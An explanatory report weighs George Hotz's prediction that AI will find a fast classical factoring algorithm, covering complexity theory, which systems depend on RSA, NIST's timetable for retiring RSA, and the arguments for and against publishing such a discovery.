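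AI is much less likely to settle factoring by proving that it is hard. Factoring is in NP, so a proof that it lies outside P would also prove P ≠ NP, and would refute the conjecture that Recht finds plausible. Proving VP ≠ VNP falls far short of proving P ≠ NP, because an arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also examine single digits and use them to choose its next step. To show how large the gap can be, Fortnow points out that deciding whether a simple circuit of "and" and "or" gates can ever output "true" is NP-complete, but a few random trials will almost certainly reveal whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero. He concludes in Computational Complexity that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

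Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm, since some problems in NP do have one and factoring could be among them. For the foreseeable future, then, the realistic outcomes are that somebody finds such an algorithm or that the question stays open.

### Fortnow's caution and the missing failures

Fortnow had already warned against extrapolating from AI's successes. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, published on the Computational Complexity blog on 10 June 2026, he wrote that for every AI proof there are "hundreds of problems" on which people have tried AI and seen no progress. He did not expect anyone, human or machine, to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. His warning applies to any forecast based on a list of solved problems, though he was not replying to Hotz.

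Suppose AI attempts 1,000 open problems and solves 20. If only the 20 make the news, readers see only successes, although the success rate was 2%. AI companies also choose the problems and can drop those that are going badly. Outsiders don't know how many attempts were behind the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October. With factoring, successes may also go unreported because they are kept secret.

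Selection can't explain everything, however. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP were at the top of mathematicians' lists of open problems for decades, so nobody picked them out only after AI had solved them. Fortnow warned in June of a "huge chasm" between Erdős's problems and the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved one of the latter, the Riemann hypothesis, just over five months later. He also complained that he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of something trivial about P, but by November he was reporting a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP.

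His mathematical argument has held up better, and part of it supports Hotz. He writes that polynomial-time algorithms can work in "strange and mysterious ways", and invents an example for the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a group of k points all linked to one another. His algorithm calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the network, and answers yes if two of those in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out this algorithm and infinitely many others, however odd. A fast factoring algorithm might be just as odd, which is one reason why decades of failed attempts using sensible methods can't rule it out.

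### Forecasts and Hotz's later posts

Published forecasts for classical factoring are hard to find. Hotz gives a rough date but no probability. Recht joked on social media about why he wouldn't be surprised if RSA had been broken, then apologised when people took him seriously.

Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 95% after it, and 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. If P = NP, factoring is in P, so anyone who shares his latest figure must give at least a 4% chance that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists. The figure sets no upper limit on that chance, because factoring could be in P even if P ≠ NP. His numbers are more useful as an example of how a specialist responds to AI's results, since two of the most surprising theorems in the history of his field changed his confidence by two percentage points and one point.

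Hotz's own view of AI has changed much more. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 11 July 2026), he argued against a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves itself so fast that it soon overwhelms everyone else. He believed in this when he was younger, until he began making physical products. He wrote that intelligence doesn't get parts delivered sooner, and that a chip takes three months to make even though people are barely involved. He also mocked a science-fiction novel in which an AI takes over by discovering a trick of quantum physics, and insisted that machines have no magic tricks.

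This is compatible with his prediction, since writing 500 lines of Python doesn't require waiting for new hardware. Yet a short program that suddenly opened phones and bank accounts would be an exceptionally dramatic result for mathematics.

By 30 November he was more impressed. He reported in geohot that GPT-6.2 Astra often wrote short blocks of code better than he would, and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was the first model to beat him at writing kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Fable 5.2, directing other models, had built a server that performed better than one he could have written in a limited time. He said that at the time of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 he had expected progress from current methods to level off, and he called that expectation "dumb". He now takes AI safety more seriously, and thinks it unlikely but possible that someone will gain a decisive advantage over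 everyone else.

The post doesn't mention factoring, although the rumours were at their height that week. The tasks that changed his mind also differ from finding a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. A program can time a kernel and run tests on a server within minutes, so a model gets constant feedback on whether it is improving. A model looking for a factoring algorithm may get no sign that it is close until it has the decisive idea, and that idea may not exist.

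## What a polynomial-time algorithm would break, and whether to publish it

In the geohot post, Hotz expects a published factoring algorithm to undo at once ownership of cryptocurrency, control over who may log in to computers, and Apple's control over iPhone software. To do this, the algorithm would have to be fast in practice as well as polynomial-time. Even then, it would not break Bitcoin, whose signatures don't depend on factoring.

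### How fast the algorithm would have to be

For an RSA-2048 key, n is 2048, so an n³ algorithm would take 2^33 steps and an n^12 algorithm would take 2^132, about 33,000 times the 2^117 steps given by the formula for the number field sieve. An n^12 algorithm would therefore prove Hotz's mathematical prediction right without making RSA-2048 keys any easier to break.

The table gives the times for other exponents, assuming each machine performs a billion steps a second and many machines can share the work perfectly. The times leave out constant factors, which could make them all much longer.

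| Running time | Steps for a 2,048-bit N | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 2^33 | 9 seconds | an instant |
| n⁴ | 2^44 | 5 hours | under a second |
| n⁵ | 2^55 | 14 months | 36 seconds |
| n⁶ | 2^66 | 2,300 years | 20 hours |
| n⁷ | 2^77 | 5 million years | 5 years |
| n^12 | 2^132 | over 10^23 years | over 10^17 years |

Hotz imagines anyone with a laptop breaking keys, which would require a running time with an exponent of about 4 or less. If the running time were n⁶, a government or a large cloud company could break a chosen key in a day, but a hobbyist could not break one at all. That would make large institutions more powerful, the opposite of what Hotz wants.

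Longer keys would help against a slow polynomial algorithm. Decrypting a message with an n-bit RSA key takes the owner roughly n³ steps using long multiplication. A key ten times as long makes decryption about a thousand times slower, but it makes an n⁶ attack a million times slower. If factoring also took n³ steps, longer keys would slow the owner and the attacker equally, and no key length would make RSA secure.

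Even an impractical algorithm would be a good reason to abandon RSA, because people would try to improve it. An improvement from n^12 to n^6, like the one made to the 2002 primality test, would cut the factoring time on a million machines from over 10^17 years to 20 hours.

### Which systems depend on factoring

RSA's most important use is in signatures. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a signed record that links the bank's web address to a public key. If the company that signs certificates uses RSA, anyone who factors its N can make a valid certificate for a fake bank. Likewise, anyone who factors a software company's N can sign a malicious update as that company.

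ABI Research's *U.S. NIST Publishes Draft Guidance*, about a November 2024 draft, calls RSA the most widely used algorithm for signatures and certificates. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the NSA's December guidance still allows RSA for root certificates, on which all other certificates depend.

RSA matters less for keeping web traffic secret, because modern browsers use it only to check who is at the other end. They agree on a secret key by other means. According to Ryan, most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, as do OpenSSH, Signal and iMessage, but post-quantum signatures are much less common. A fast factoring algorithm would therefore do more damage to proof of identity than to secrecy. But anyone who kept copies of old messages encrypted with RSA could read them, and changing keys now would not prevent that.

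Cryptocurrency is Hotz's weakest example. As The Rupture Brief explains, the signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments rely on elliptic curves, and nobody knows how to use a factoring algorithm to break those. P = BQP would threaten them too, but only if the classical version of Shor's algorithm were fast in practice.

Bitcoin may be more at risk from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that bitcoin fell to a two-year low after the NSA's warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) suspects that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, the size Bitcoin uses, and thinks RSA might still be acceptable for a while. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA had already specified larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance and might have recommended them again even without a new attack.

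Hotz is partly right about SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. The computer keeps a list of approved public keys, and a user logs in by signing with the matching secret key. If an approved key uses RSA, anyone who factors its N can log in as that user. But OpenSSH, the most common version, has created elliptic-curve keys by default since 2023. Administrators can also quickly delete RSA keys from the list once they know the keys are unsafe.

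An iPhone checks Apple's signature on its system software when it starts. A factoring algorithm could defeat this check only on phones that use RSA for it. On those phones the break could be permanent, because Apple builds the first public key into a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. Other locked devices don't rely on factoring. The PlayStation 3 checked elliptic-curve signatures, and hackers worked out Sony's secret key because Sony had reused a number that should have been random for each signature.

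A factoring algorithm wouldn't break symmetric encryption either, because both sides share one secret key and there is no public number to factor. NAESB, a North American standards body for the energy industry, lists AES, the most widely used symmetric system, as resistant even to quantum computers.

| System | What it relies on | With fast factoring | With fast classical versions of all quantum algorithms |
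|---|---|---|---|
| RSA certificates and signatures | factoring | broken | broken |
| RSA keys for SSH | factoring | broken | broken |
| Elliptic-curve keys for SSH | elliptic curves | unaffected | broken |
| Bitcoin signatures | elliptic curves | unaffected | broken |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | lattices | unaffected | no known practical attack |
| AES | a shared secret key | unaffected | no known practical attack |

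Hotz also hopes that public-key cryptography is theoretically impossible. Neither of his claims would come close to proving that. Besides the lattice systems, NIST has standardised a signature scheme called SLH-DSA that relies only on hash functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. To rule out digital signatures altogether, someone would have to show that no such functions exist. A practical proof that P = NP would show that, but predicting one is much bolder than what Hotz predicts.

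### The timetable for retiring RSA

The US government already plans to retire RSA because of quantum computers. NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October. The plan has two stages, "deprecated" and "disallowed". According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, a deprecated algorithm is discouraged but still permitted with restrictions, while a disallowed one is no longer approved.

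NIST will deprecate every approved key size of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). The 2024 draft had applied that date only to the weaker key sizes, such as RSA-2048. NIST will disallow both systems after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Federal agencies have earlier targets of 2030 for the methods that set up secret keys and 2031 for signatures.

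These dates may soon change. Soghoian reports that on 3 December NIST promised a more aggressive timetable. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they now planned to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

If the algorithm Hotz predicts takes "a decade or two" to arrive, it will come after NIST has stopped approving RSA. Many organisations outside the government follow NIST's standards, so by then the algorithm would mostly affect old messages and neglected equipment. If it is "just a few models away", much of the world will still be using RSA.

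The official advice is the same in either case. NIST tells organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum systems, starting with the most critical ones. The NSA asks operators of national security systems to record which algorithms each system uses (quoted in Garrett 2026, *What do we do with keys?*) and tells them to find and remove methods it has not approved (reported in Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto 2026) adds that systems should be "agile", so that operators can replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding everything.

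Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies also signed, supports the government's advice.

### Hotz's case for immediate release

Hotz objects to public-key cryptography because it lets manufacturers control products after selling them. An iPhone, for example, accepts only system software signed with a secret key that Apple keeps. The owner can't get around this by spending money or opening the case. If Apple stops updating a phone, its owner can't simply install another company's system. Hotz also says that public-key cryptography enforces class divides, though he gives no example.

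A better argument for release is that a secret algorithm would in some ways be more dangerous than a public one. Its holder could read messages and forge signatures while everyone else still trusted RSA. If the algorithm were public, people would at least know to stop using RSA.

But the freedom Hotz hopes for would not last, because Apple could switch to post-quantum signatures in its next phone and lock it as firmly as before. Only owners of older devices would gain permanently. This may not bother Hotz, since the biblical Jubilee was also only an occasional reset of debt and slavery.

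Meanwhile, the harm would fall on other people. Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, home Wi-Fi, cars and power grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The signature check that stops an iPhone's owner from changing its system software also stops a criminal from doing so. A hospital can't replace the software in its scanners overnight, and may have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a new version.

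Immediate release could widen the divides Hotz complains about. Large technology companies have specialists who can replace RSA quickly, while small businesses, clinics and town councils often depend on suppliers to do it. Even without attacks, a rushed replacement would do damage. Soghoian warns that it costs far more than a planned one and can disable important systems.

### How companies disclosed their discoveries in 2026

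Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the people who can repair it, agree on a delay, and then publish. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that chips made by Infineon were generating weak RSA keys. They gave the company eight months before announcing the flaw.

That case also shows how hard it is to keep part of a discovery secret. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled that the researchers first announced the attack without the details, and someone else worked them out within a week. A general factoring algorithm would be harder to handle because replacing RSA everywhere takes years.

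Google tried another approach in spring 2026, when it found a more efficient way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with a quantum computer. It published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof showed that Google had two quantum circuits, one needing at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

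To produce the proof, Google ran a program that tested the secret circuits 9,024 times and counted their gates. Readers can verify that the program ran correctly and that the circuits passed, but not that the circuits would work on every input. One reader of Aaronson's post dismissed the exercise as meaningless, then changed his mind after Craig Gidney and another commenter explained it.

Aaronson doubted that hiding the circuits would achieve much, since other groups now knew that such circuits existed and might soon find them. He had first wondered whether quantum computing was approaching the point that nuclear physics reached in 1940, when scientists stopped publishing. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected told him that they had decades of experience with this question, and that the answer was to publish.

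Anthropic published its lattice papers in full, two weeks after it briefed several cryptographers. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the US government also received drafts in advance. The delay gave outsiders time to assess the results, and CIRG had a statement ready on the day the papers appeared.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been much more secretive about the weaknesses they found in cryptography now in use, withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. Anthropic argues that testing models for such abilities gives defenders time to prepare, and that other laboratories could make the same discoveries.

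These secret weaknesses are the closest comparison to a fast factoring algorithm. Nobody could use the lattice attack in practice, and Google's circuits need a machine that doesn't exist yet, but criminals could use a 500-line Python program for factoring the day it was published. The cryptographers' advice to Aaronson therefore doesn't apply directly to Hotz's case.

### What secrecy costs

The events of late November and early December show that withholding information also does harm. On 29 November Lemmer-Webber (2026), a free-software developer, passed on rumours of a factoring breakthrough and advised people to replace RSA keys with elliptic-curve ones. Within days, people had begun to suspect elliptic curves instead. If Valsorda is right, those who followed the advice may have replaced a sound key with a weaker one.

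Better-informed people also caused confusion. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Matthew Prince of Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA was affected, then backed off and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

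Soghoian blames the panic on the lack of solid information. He wants the government to brief academic cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak publicly on its behalf. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it both breaks and protects codes, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret. This argument for openness fits Hotz's politics best.

A compromise would be to announce which system is weak and roughly how much computation an attack would take, but keep the method secret for a limited time. For factoring, publishing the prime factors of a challenge number would be enough to prove the claim. The announcement would encourage others, including people with powerful AI models, to search for the same method, so it might not stay secret for long. That risk is probably worth taking, because RSA is so widely used and people can replace it only if they know they need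 to. Releasing the method immediately would give them the same warning, but it would also give attackers a working program.

The person who finds the algorithm may not get to decide whether to publish it. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, warned researchers against using AI on problems that might break cryptography. He named integer factorisation as one of them and said a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Google and Anthropic have paused their work on cryptography at the NSA's request.

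The NSA has proposed that people doing sensitive work of this kind need security clearances and that the agency see important findings first. Under those rules, releasing the algorithm, which Hotz calls a "legal" act of freedom fighting, might no longer be legal for an employee with a clearance. A hobbyist would not need a clearance to study factoring at home, but the rules would limit how far customers could use commercial AI models to find weaknesses in encryption.
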